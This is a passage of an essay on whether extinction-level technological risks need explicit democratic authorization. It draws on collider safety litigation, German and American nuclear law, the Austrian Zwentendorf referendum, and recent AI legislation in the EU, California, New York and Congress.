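The laboratory asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. They relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles that have been striking the Moon and other objects in space for billions of years. They reasoned that if such collisions could destroy a world, the Moon would be gone. Three theorists at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, also concluded that the machine was safe.

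Press interest faded after these reviews. A Cambridge physicist later showed that both contained serious mathematical errors that understated the risk, but the press did not return to the subject. The public's calm was therefore weak evidence of informed acceptance, since people had heard the reassurance but not the correction. Some outsiders remained unconvinced. The physicist Francesco Calogero complained that many colleagues cared more about public relations than about stating the facts objectively, and the American judge Richard Posner concluded from a cost-benefit analysis that the collider was probably not worth the risk.

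CERN was then building a much more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, five theorists working at CERN, reviewed its safety and found no risk from strangelets, black holes or the other feared events. One of the five, Michelangelo Mangano, said in a 2008 lecture that most of CERN's member governments were desperate for a chance to close the laboratory. The reviewers therefore had a strong interest in finding the collider safe, although other physicists could check their reasoning.

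The collider had much more public backing than the imagined firm. Twenty European states paid for CERN, and each had one vote on its council. Politicians could have refused the money, as the US Congress did when it abandoned an even larger collider in Texas in 1993. *LHC Projekt*, a research paper for the German Bundestag, discussed the disaster scenarios before the collider started. But these governments were deciding whether to fund physics research, and none of them held a vote on whether to accept the risk of the feared catastrophe.

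### The lawsuits

Opponents then turned to the courts. A suit in Switzerland failed because CERN's treaty with the country protects it from Swiss courts. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a temporary halt, in a short email that gave no reasons.

Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, arguing that US agencies should have studied the collider's environmental impact before helping to build it. According to the ruling, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and could attend CERN's council but not vote. The judge held that this was not a "major Federal action," so the court had no jurisdiction. Ashley Tan reported in a law journal that the government had also argued Sancho faced no injury particular to him, since the collider could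 affect him only by destroying the whole world.

The judge accepted that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists," but thought it belonged in the political process. That process offered the plaintiffs little help, because their country had no vote at CERN and had already delivered its share of the equipment. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, finding that Wagner had only a speculative fear of future harm and that a ruling against the US government would not affect the collider.

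Johnson argues that courts can stop an activity because of risk alone. In 1946 a US appeals court heard a case about a Kentucky coal mine that might cause a landslide onto a railroad. The trial judge had refused to stop the mining, since a slide would kill people only if it happened at exactly the wrong time and place. The appeals court disagreed and wrote that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds." But both sides had called expert witnesses, and the judges had authority over the mine.

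The most detailed ruling came from Germany's constitutional court. A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to press CERN to run the collider at lower energies, because she feared that the Earth might have less than five years left. Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) applied its rule for nuclear power, that the acceptable probability of harm falls as the potential harm grows, and held that a disaster of apocalyptic scale must be practically excluded given current science and technology. Under the ruling, the state must take precautions if scientists are seriously discussing how such a disaster could happen, and must stop if it is itself taking part. The court also held that all citizens must bear uncertainty beyond the limits of human knowledge.

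The woman lost because, in the English wording SBS reported, she could not offer "a coherent account of how her fears would come about." The court thought that if the state had to disprove every warning, anyone could block any experiment by inventing a disaster. A higher administrative court in Münster later rejected her case too, citing CERN's safety reports, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

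The German ruling would count heavily against the imagined firm, although the executive could point out that the courts let CERN's machine run despite some people's fears that it would end the world. CERN's physicists denied that there was a danger, but the firm's own engineers accept that there is one, which is the kind of substantiated warning the woman could not provide. The German court also held that the legislature and the government are responsible for deciding whether to allow research with uncertain effects, and it did not treat the public's lack of concern as permission.

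### Rees's threshold

The CERN theorists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider called it safe to run for 500 million years. If that means the risk of killing everyone was at most one in 500 million each year, then with six billion people alive in 1999, the expected toll was up to 12 deaths a year. The real figure may well have been zero. But physicists have no special expertise in judging whether learning about particles would justify 12 expected deaths a year.

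The British astronomer Martin Rees drew a similar distinction in *Our Final Hour* (2003). He proposed that nobody should run an experiment that could conceivably end the world unless the general public, or a representative group of it, is satisfied that the risk, as estimated by experts, is below the level they collectively find acceptable.

This is much more demanding than informal acceptance, because someone has to tell people about the danger and ask them before the experiment begins. Voters also don't have to judge the physics. If the public chose a risk limit of one in a billion, it could apply the same limit to the next collider without debating again whether discovery is worth the risk of death.

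The proposed threshold is useful only to the extent that the risk estimate is reliable, and both of the 1999 reviews contained errors. The limit should also depend on the benefit, since people might reasonably accept more risk for a vaccine than for a new particle. Rees's proposal also leaves open who would speak for the public and whether experimenters would have to follow their answer.

### From "it was accepted" to "it was rightful"

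The collider has run for years without destroying the Earth, but that doesn't show whether the decision to run it was right. As Johnson notes, someone can drive negligently all day without hurting anybody.

Similarly, people came to accept cars and other technologies, but this is a fact about descriptive legitimacy, and the executive needs an argument that such acceptance can create a right. The best argument may be an analogy with agency law. If an employee signs a contract without permission, her employer can approve it afterward, and the law then treats her as if she had been authorized when she signed. The public might have approved the car after the fact in the same way.

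But an employer can generally do this only if she knows the important facts and is free to reject the contract. Most Americans did not know the facts about modified food. And by the time people understood what cars had done to cities, many lived where they could not get to work without a car. Winner observed that technologies like these become so much a part of life that people can hardly imagine living without them. So later acceptance may reflect both how far people have adapted to a technology and whether it was worth having.

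A firm can't take an extinction-level risk now and count on the public to approve it later, because the public could do so only if the catastrophe hadn't happened.

### Local, gradual and reversible harm

Past acceptance also depended on the kind of harm the technologies did. A car crash kills a few people in one place, and others can then redesign the car or the road.

Refrigerators show that societies can correct a technology's harm after adopting it even when the harm is global. From the 1930s, manufacturers cooled refrigerators with chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects everyone on Earth from ultraviolet light, including people who had never owned a refrigerator. Governments agreed on a treaty to limit the gases in 1987, and scientists expect most of the ozone layer to recover by around the middle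 of this century. This correction was possible because the damage built up slowly enough for scientists to detect it and governments to respond.

Whether harm is gradual therefore seems to matter more than whether it is local, because gradual harm gives people time to change their minds. A sudden catastrophe would give them no time, even if the technology that caused it had spread slowly and everyone had grown used to it.

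### The technologies that history leaves out

The executive's examples are also a biased sample. Telephones and antibiotics come to mind because people kept them. Asbestos, leaded gasoline and the chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators also spread through use. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923 and damaged children's brains for decades before governments banned it. Millions of people bought these products, and few protested. If buying a product made it legitimate, these would have been legitimate too.

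A historian can correct this bias by adding the failures to the list, but not for technologies that end humanity, because no one would be left to record them. Suppose twenty past technologies each carried a 5 percent chance of causing extinction. Humanity would have had about a 36 percent chance of surviving all of them, and a historian among the survivors would see the same record of no extinctions as if all twenty had been perfectly safe. Even if she treats humanity's survival as evidence, it favors the possibility that all twenty were safe over the possibility that each carried a 5 percent risk by less than three to one.

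## How was nuclear power authorized?

The executive's history omits nuclear power. The legislatures of the United States and West Germany passed laws permitting commercial nuclear plants before companies built them. Most people paid little attention at first, so nuclear power offers a rare chance to compare public silence with public decisions about the same danger. A reactor accident could not end humanity, but it could kill or displace many people who had never chosen the risk.

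### A law that few people noticed

West Germany adopted its Atomic Energy Act in December 1959, and one of the Act's stated aims was to promote nuclear power. Winter (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*, describes a broad postwar agreement among the political parties that nuclear power would make people better off. The Act required a license to build or run a reactor, and applicants had to take every precaution that current science and technology showed to be necessary. Companies built 32 commercial reactors under the Act between 1962 and 1989.

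The public had a formal chance to object to each plant. Danzmann describes the procedure in *The Challenge of Public Hearings as Experienced in the FRG*, a 1975 article in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Officials had to announce the project in their gazette and in a local newspaper, let people read the documents, give them thirty days to object in writing and then hold a hearing. This meets some of Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, since there was a set period for objections and an office that received them. But nobody had told the neighbors that their silence would count as agreement, and they could not veto the plant by objecting.

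Danzmann, who worked at a reactor safety institute that advised the licensing authorities, recalled that the early hearings were peaceful and that the public hardly noticed the plans. The few objectors nearly all lived close by and complained about a particular plant, not about nuclear energy in general.

Danzmann thought people were quiet because they knew little about the subject, trusted the authorities, and did not expect to take part in decisions. He thought approval had little to do with it. People knew little partly because the experts saw no need to tell them more. Many had been uneasy about radiation since Hiroshima, but any resistance was passive. Danzmann guessed that most people were indifferent and might have favored nuclear power in a poll, but that a majority turned against a plant once somebody proposed it near their homes.

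These are an insider's impressions, not survey results. Danzmann was unsympathetic to the protesters, some of whom he called "compulsive grumblers and half-wits," so he had no obvious reason to understate the public's earlier support. He also admitted that more and more opponents were well informed.

The period of little protest against nuclear power ended in the late 1960s and early 1970s. In 1975 protesters began a nine-month occupation of the site of a planned plant at Wyhl, on the upper Rhine. In 1981 about 50,000 people rallied against another plant, at Brokdorf. An official who took the lack of protest in 1965 for lasting approval would have been badly wrong by 1975.

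### The farmer's lawsuit

The most important legal test concerned a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it uses by turning uranium into plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. According to *The SNR 300 Fast Breeder in the Ups and Downs of its History* (Marth, 1994), scientists at Karlsruhe set up Germany's breeder project in April 1960, a few months after the Atomic Energy Act.

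The authorities granted the first construction permit for Kalkar in December 1972. Joseph Maas, whose farm was within a mile of the site, sued to have the permit revoked. A court in Düsseldorf dismissed his case in 1973, finding that the permit violated none of his rights. Maas appealed to a higher administrative court in Münster, which sided with him on a broader question than the one he had first raised.

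In August 1977 the Münster judges suspended the case and asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court whether the Act was constitutional. They thought it was unconstitutional, at least where it let officials license breeder reactors. According to an abstract of their decision, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), they believed the Act violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law. In their view, parliament had a duty to set more concrete rules for a technology with such serious consequences for public safety and citizens' rights.

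The referral had political effects before anyone ruled on it. About 35,000 opponents gathered at Kalkar that September. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's parliamentary paper *Drucksache 8/1940*, the cabinet had officials examine an amendment that would list the permitted reactor types and restrict breeders. The government wanted parliament to end the legal uncertainty soon. One farmer's objection had thus brought the government close to asking parliament for the explicit decision that the Münster judges thought was missing.

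### Only the legislature may decide

In *Kalkar Case 1*, decided on August 8, 1978, the Federal Constitutional Court began by rejecting the idea that parliament must make every important political decision. The constitution gives some of these decisions to the chancellor, the president and other officials. They too have democratic legitimacy, although voters directly elect only the members of parliament.

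The judges then explained that government acts that significantly affect citizens' freedom and equality need a basis in law, and that the legislature itself must make the crucial choices in fundamental areas, especially where basic rights are at stake. Whether to permit nuclear energy was such a choice because it could greatly change people's freedom, equality and general living conditions. "Only the legislature has the authority to make such a decision," the judges wrote. They added that the same applied to the rules for licensing reactors.

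On this reasoning, the imagined firm's fifty million customers would not matter. Germans had been using nuclear electricity for years by 1978, and the judges did not treat that use as a substitute for a statute.

The executive could reply that the ruling limits what officials may permit, and the firm has never asked them to permit its process. But the German constitution also requires the state to protect people's lives against dangers that private companies create. A government that left a known risk of mass death unregulated because nobody had applied for a license might well violate that duty. The executive could still dispute this because, as Winter notes, the courts give the government, and especially the legislature, wide discretion in how to protect people.

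### What parliament did not have to examine

The critic must also accept the rest of the ruling, which requires less of parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament had already made the necessary decision in the Atomic Energy Act, which covered fast breeder reactors. Parliament did not have to state that it accepted their risks, or even examine the technology first, although the Münster judges feared that a plutonium industry could endanger individual freedom.

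The judges excused this gap because Kalkar was a prototype. Parliament would not decide on large-scale use of breeders until the 1990s at the earliest, and the prototype was supposed to help it prepare for that decision. Nobody could yet know whether the technology would prove useful or harmful. The judges thought elected politicians should take responsibility for choosing under such uncertainty, since a court had no legal standard for making the choice.

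Parliament could also leave the safety details to officials, who were better placed to keep up with new knowledge.

This part of the ruling gives the executive little basis to argue that some existing law on companies or product safety already covers the firm's process. The 1959 Atomic Energy Act could cover a reactor that lawmakers had barely considered, but it was a law about nuclear fission, which they knew was dangerous and set up a licensing system for. A companies act has no rules on who may risk a global catastrophe.

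The argument about prototypes doesn't help the executive either, because nobody can safely try out a plant that could kill everyone.

The judges held that the constitution may oblige the legislature to re-examine the law if new developments call the original decision into question. All branches of government must try to recognize dangers in time. This makes a statute more like a social license, which some writers see as provisional permission, except that a named body must review the statute. But the duty is hard to enforce, because the judges mostly let politicians decide whether a new danger had become probable. No German court ever ordered the government to give up nuclear power.

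### A smaller chance for a larger harm

The Act did not allow a plant to cause damage, but officials could license one even if they could not completely rule out a future accident. Residual risk is the danger that remains after every precaution the law requires. Kersten (2012) explains in *A Farewell to Residual Risk* that the Constitutional Court distinguished risks the state must prevent from those citizens must tolerate because nobody can eliminate them.

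The judges held that the worse a possible accident is, the less likely it must be, a rule they later applied to CERN's collider. They gave no numbers. According to Winter, specialists commonly understood the rule to mean that a core meltdown with a leak in the containment (the strong shell around the reactor) should happen less than about once in a million years at each plant.

The imagined firm would fall far short of the rule. Marth reports that a 1979 German study estimated up to 14,500 immediate deaths from the worst accident at a conventional reactor. Suppose that a yearly chance of one in a million is acceptable for an accident of that size, and that the acceptable chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that killed eight billion people would kill about 550,000 times as many, so its yearly chance would have to be below about one in 550 billion. The firm's original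 estimate of one in ten thousand is about 55 million times that limit.

The judges didn't prescribe a formula, so officials could choose a less strict one. If the acceptable chance fell only with the square root of the number of deaths, the limit would be about one in 740 million. The firm's risk would still be roughly 74,000 times that limit.

Neither parliament nor the voters chose the figure of one in a million. It came from engineers and officials, who accepted after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 that a meltdown and a containment failure were more likely than they had thought. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the courts also stopped treating terrorism against nuclear plants as part of the residual risk. A neighbor could sue on the ground that a catastrophic accident was more likely than the authorities assumed, but not to reduce the residual risk, because the courts held that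 citizens had to tolerate it.

### Two votes for Kalkar

The Constitutional Court published the main principles of its ruling on December 8, 1978. Six days later the Bundestag voted to continue building the Kalkar reactor. It also required another vote before the reactor could start.

Marth, who led the breeder project at Karlsruhe from 1978 and regretted how it ended, describes the bargaining before the first vote. Six members of the Free Democrats, the smaller party in the governing coalition, intended to vote against the reactor. They agreed to abstain after three ministers from their party indicated that they would resign if the six voted against it. The members of parliament were therefore partly deciding whether to keep the government together.

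Preparation for the second vote was more thorough. A commission of politicians and outside experts studied the reactor and ordered a risk analysis from scientists who disagreed about breeders. The scientists critical of breeders submitted their part months late, and most of the commission thought it unsound. Eleven of the sixteen members then recommended letting the reactor start, and the Bundestag agreed in December 1982.

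By this point parliament had done much more than it had in 1959. It had considered a specific reactor, heard evidence from both sides and kept the power to refuse. But the expected cost had risen from about 1.5 billion marks to 6.5 billion, and the builders had already committed more than half of that. Beck's complaint that companies spend the money before politicians decide applies here too, although the government was paying for much of the work.

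The builders finished the reactor in 1985, but it never ran. In Germany the states license nuclear plants on behalf of the federal government. The governing party in North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power, and the state refused the operating license. In 1990 the Constitutional Court confirmed that the federal government could give states binding instructions about such licenses, but the project's backers abandoned it in March 1991.

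It isn't obvious which side was more democratic. The Bundestag had approved the reactor twice, while the state government answered to the voters who lived nearest to it. Similarly, at Wyhl the courts upheld the first permit, but the state refused to issue any more because the protests continued. The protesters, who had no legal power to stop the plant, succeeded by persuading politicians who did.

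### How Germany withdrew permission

The Greens, a party that grew largely out of the protest movement, first won seats in the national parliament in 1983. The Social Democrats turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl. The two parties formed a government in 1998, and in 2002 parliament banned new plants and limited each existing one to a fixed amount of electricity, equal to about 32 years of operation. In 2010 a different coalition extended the plants' lives by an average of twelve years.

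The extension lasted only months. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered Germany's oldest reactors to stop, and at the end of that month voters in Baden-Württemberg removed a state government that had strongly supported nuclear power. The Bundestag then voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors at once and the other nine by the end of 2022. During the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, parliament let the last three run until April 2023.

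After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German parliament passed a law to leave nuclear power sooner. An ethics commission that advised the government accepted that German reactors were no more dangerous than before, but argued that more people now saw a large accident as a real possibility. The energy companies sued. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law and held that parliament could use Fukushima as a reason to speed up the exit, even without new findings about the danger.

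A legislature may therefore withdraw permission because people have changed their minds about a risk, but it may have to compensate companies, especially if it told investors how long the permission would last. The judges told parliament to provide for two kinds of loss. Two companies could no longer produce much of the electricity that the 2002 law had promised them, and some companies might have invested in their plants because they trusted the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the four energy companies about 2.4 billion euros.

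The critic has reason to be uneasy that the government negotiated the 2002, 2010 and 2011 changes with the four big energy companies before parliament voted. Winter notes that lawyers disagree about whether this undermined parliament's independence. The companies could bargain because they supplied much of the country's electricity, which gave them influence that Maas and his neighbors never had.

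Second, Germany's decision to give up nuclear power depended on disasters in other countries. Winter, who has worked as a lawyer in nuclear cases and thinks the exit was right, doubts that it would have happened without Chernobyl and Fukushima. No country could learn from an extinction-level disaster in the same way, because no one would survive it.

### Congress chooses to try

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies in the US own and run nuclear reactors under a federal license. Companies and their insurers were unwilling to cover an unlimited loss from an accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It capped the total compensation for one accident at $560 million, of which the government would provide up to $500 million.

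A federal study from the same year estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and do up to $7 billion in property damage. Compensation under the liability cap would have covered 8 percent of that damage, and victims would have borne the rest unless Congress voted them more money. Congress had authorized nuclear power on stated terms, but they were harsh for people who lived near a plant. It has since raised the cap many times over.

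German victims were not clearly better protected financially. Danzmann reports that critics in Germany thought the 500 million marks then available might provide no more than 15,000 marks per person after a large disaster. Germany later made operators' liability unlimited, but Winter points out that no operator could pay for an accident like Fukushima.

Opponents of American nuclear plants also went to court, but in 1978 the Supreme Court said in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* that courts were mostly the wrong place for their objections. In one of the disputes the case covered, Consumers Power had applied in 1969 for a permit to build a plant at Midland, Michigan. An appeals court sent the permit back years later, partly because a report by expert safety advisers mentioned "other problems" without explaining them in terms that ordinary readers could understand.

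The Supreme Court reversed this decision. The justices wrote that nuclear energy might or might not turn out to be cheap and safe, but Congress had chosen "to at least try" it. Courts could check whether officials had followed the procedures in the law, but they could not reopen the basic choice, even if it later proved wrong, because that was a matter for Congress and the states. The German judges took much the same view of their own role four months later.

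One of the justices' arguments was that no member of the supposedly confused public had asked for a clearer report. This was a better argument from silence than the executive's, because there had been two weeks of hearings, the other reports were on public file, and anyone involved could have asked. But it is still a weak argument about the safety problems themselves, because a reader who doesn't understand a report may not realize that it leaves out something she needs to know.

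### Austria votes on a finished plant

Austria held a national referendum in 1978 on whether to start its first nuclear power plant. The plant, at Zwentendorf, about 35 kilometers from Vienna, was already finished, and parliament had passed a law in July to let it start. According to Wikipedia's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*, the ballot asked whether that law should take effect, so voters knew which plant a yes vote would permit. *The AAI-Page* (1998), in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, calls the vote the world's first binding national referendum on nuclear energy.

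On November 5, 1978, Austrians voted in a referendum on whether to open the Zwentendorf nuclear plant. Turnout was 64 percent, and the no side won with 50.47 percent, a margin of about 30,000 votes. The plant never opened, and in December parliament banned nuclear power.

The result partly reflected party politics. The opposition People's Party had supported the plant until 1977. The party's members campaigned harder against Zwentendorf after Chancellor Bruno Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, according to the House of Austrian History, a museum in Vienna. Some people probably voted no to get rid of Kreisky. He stayed, and in the general election six months later his party won the largest share of the vote in its history. If Austria had held only that election, Kreisky could have claimed that voters supported his nuclear policy.

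Holding the referendum after the plant was built was also expensive. The Zwentendorf power plant's *after the referendum* puts the plant's total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about a billion euros. A vote before construction would have saved most of that money, although the anti-nuclear movement had needed some years of protests, letters and public meetings to get people arguing about nuclear power at all.

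About a third of eligible Austrians voted against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, a narrow majority of the votes cast. The rest supported the plant or stayed at home, so it would have opened under a rule that counted not voting as acceptance. The government had backed the plant and could have argued that such a small majority proved little, but everyone had known before the vote that a no majority would stop it. Chancellor Kreisky accepted the outcome, though his party later looked for ways to open the plant.

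### What the laws left unsettled

West Germany's Atomic Energy Act was already in force during the quiet years, so the executive can't cite them as proof that nuclear power did well on informal acceptance. When the quiet ended, the Act meant that Maas could challenge a permit, judges could ask whether parliament had really approved breeders, and parliament could set conditions and eventually close the plants. If reactors had spread without a special license, as early household appliances did, the protesters would first have had to persuade someone to create those powers.

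The Act did not persuade them that the plants were acceptable. Winter blames this partly on the questions the licensing system excluded. Courts would not consider whether the country needed a new plant or could get its electricity another way. The answers would have shown what people were getting in return for the residual risk.

The most lasting omission was waste disposal. Other industrial plants in Germany could not get a permit without a safe way to dispose of their waste, but the Atomic Energy Act did not clearly require this of nuclear plants. Officials asked operators to show safe disposal for only six years ahead, and temporary storage was enough to meet that requirement. Germany has now closed all its reactors and still has no permanent repository for their spent fuel. People who never used the electricity or had a vote on the plants will have to look after the fuel.

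## Are statutes too slow?

West Germany could pass its Atomic Energy Act before companies built commercial reactors partly because reactors take years to build. The executive of the imagined firm can reply that many new industries move much faster. The firm's engineers change the process every few months, so a statute would describe a version that nobody uses any more. The executive argues that if a public decision will always come too late, the firm should not have to wait for one.

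### The pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that when a technology is new, a government can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was leaded petrol. Carmakers had designed engines that needed it before governments took its dangers seriously.

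Collingridge concluded that societies should prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and fix easily, though people often cite his dilemma as a reason not to regulate early. The imagined firm's process does very badly by his standard, because nobody could fix a mistake that killed everyone. The firm also can't claim that it is too early to know the danger, because its engineers have already described the catastrophe and estimated its probability.

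Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, helped popularize the term "pacing problem" for the growing gap between technology and the law. He argued in a 2011 book he co-edited that the gap exists because lawmakers write rules for the technology of their time, and because the institutions that should update those rules have become slower. American email law shows how such rules become outdated. In 1986, when storage was expensive and few people kept emails for more than 180 days, Congress let investigators obtain emails older than that without a warrant. The rule was still in the statute decades later, when keeping old emails had become common.

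Writers on AI make similar complaints. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) says policymakers keep having to chase technology, and cites Colorado, which in 2026 repealed and replaced the landmark AI law it had passed two years earlier. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, thinks public policy is falling further behind AI. He notes that Congress had not passed a cybersecurity law in response to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the AI company Anthropic had announced that spring.

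Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, agrees that Congress is behind but, unlike the executive, sees the delay as a reason to legislate sooner. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, says that AI has advanced much faster than people first assumed and that Congress already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

### Soft law and permissionless innovation

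Some scholars think governments should rely less on statutes. In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Adam Thierer defended soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and similar expectations that a government does not directly enforce. Officials can revise soft law without waiting for a legislature. For example, the US Department of Transportation published guidance on driverless cars in 2016 and updated it in 2017, 2018 and 2020. During that period, a bill on driverless cars passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

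Thierer had already argued more generally in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models. He thinks society can deal with most problems if and when they appear, and that many useful inventions would never reach anyone if innovators first had to disprove every imagined harm. He makes an exception where someone can show that an invention will cause serious harm, and he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible dangers may call for precaution.

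This exception weakens the executive's case. The executive could say that a one-in-ten-thousand chance of harm doesn't show that the process *will* cause harm, but then somebody has to decide how strong the evidence must be. If the firm decides this for its own product, the exception protects nobody.

Soft law is also easy to ignore. Marchant supports it, but in 2021 he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez catalogued 634 soft-law programs for AI and found that only about three in ten publicly described any way of enforcing or implementing their commitments. In a letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organizations welcomed AI companies' voluntary promises of transparency but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

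A voluntary code may still prevent accidents years before a statute could, so a legislature has good reason to encourage one. But a company that follows a code it helped to write is only keeping its own promise, and no voter or accountable body has decided that its activity may proceed.

Governments can also write statutes that stay current as technology changes, so they don't have to settle for a vague code. Frazier recommends that legislators specify the outcomes they want to prevent instead of the features of today's models. In the Kalkar case, Germany's Constitutional Court similarly defended the open-ended terms of the Atomic Energy Act because they let safety requirements change with scientific knowledge. A legislature can make the basic choice once and leave the details to a regulator that it can overrule.

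### How long Europe took

The European Union's AI Act is a good example of slow legislation. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had not specifically covered. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began a year later, more than four years after the proposal.

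Companies had to wait even longer to learn what most of the Act required of them. The main obligations for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in areas such as hiring, education and policing, were due to start in August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance weren't ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment to postpone the deadline. Parliament and the member states failed to agree on it in April 2026 but did so in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. Most stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027, more than six and a half years after the original proposal.

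These dates support Marchant, but European legislators can move quickly when a deadline is close, and they passed the amendment in a little over seven months. Much of the remaining delay came from the experts writing the standards, so a faster vote in Parliament would not have removed it. As Cooley notes, the amendment left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 as planned. The delay therefore mainly affected rules about hiring software and medical devices rather than frontier AI.

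The Act forbids some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It lets companies sell high-risk systems that meet detailed requirements. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval to release a model. The Commission can order a dangerous model off the market.

This is at most a partial authorization of frontier AI. Elected legislators knew that companies were selling these models in Europe and set terms for them. They did not decide how large a chance of catastrophe was acceptable, and people outside the EU had no part in the decision.

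### Faster laws in California and New York

American states have moved much faster. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 53 in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Even counting from February 2024, when Wiener introduced a stricter bill that Newsom later vetoed, California took less than two years.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined to include incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not retaliate against employees who warn of such dangers. But nobody has to approve the plan, and the law does not let the state refuse permission for a model. A developer's compliance with SB 53 is therefore not evidence that Californians have authorized its risks.

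New York's RAISE Act is similar. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The June version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The changes removed that ban, and the law now mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

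So a legislature can act within a year if it asks only for information. That information is useful, since officials can't judge a risk they don't know about, but passing a disclosure law quickly is easier than deciding whether a dangerous activity should go ahead.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has been slower than either state. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they and several colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September committees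 had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three competing proposals, none of which was law in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

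Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act requires the least, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. It would rely on independent organizations to check models, and the government could intervene if it found one too dangerous. If the government did not block a model, the developer would have met a legal requirement, but no official would necessarily have approved the model.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the government licensed it. This comes closest to democratic authorization, because a regulator that Congress created for the purpose would decide on a particular model under stated terms. Hashim and colleagues note that the act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That existing practice weakens the claim that governments can't keep up with AI, although an administration acting without a specific law can change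 its terms without asking Congress.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy drafted the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even employees used them, and models would have to meet government standards. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities. Developers would face civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

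Hashim and colleagues think SAFE is the strongest of the three bills, but they criticize its timetable. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even a vote in December 2026 would have little effect until the middle of 2028. But the power to halt a dangerous model would start almost immediately, because the drafters separated the one power that can't wait from the standards that officials need time to write.

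| Law or bill | First proposed | When it applies | Does it authorize frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2025 for general-purpose models; December 2027 for most high-risk systems | Partly: it sets terms for selling models but requires no approval |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | No: it mainly requires disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | No: it mainly requires disclosure |
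| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Not law | No: it requires evaluation and lets officials block a model |
| MONITOR Act | December 2026 | Not law | Yes: each advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | November 2026 (outline) | Not law; most measures 18 months after passage | Nearly: models must meet public standards, and officials could block release |

### Seven months in Cambridge

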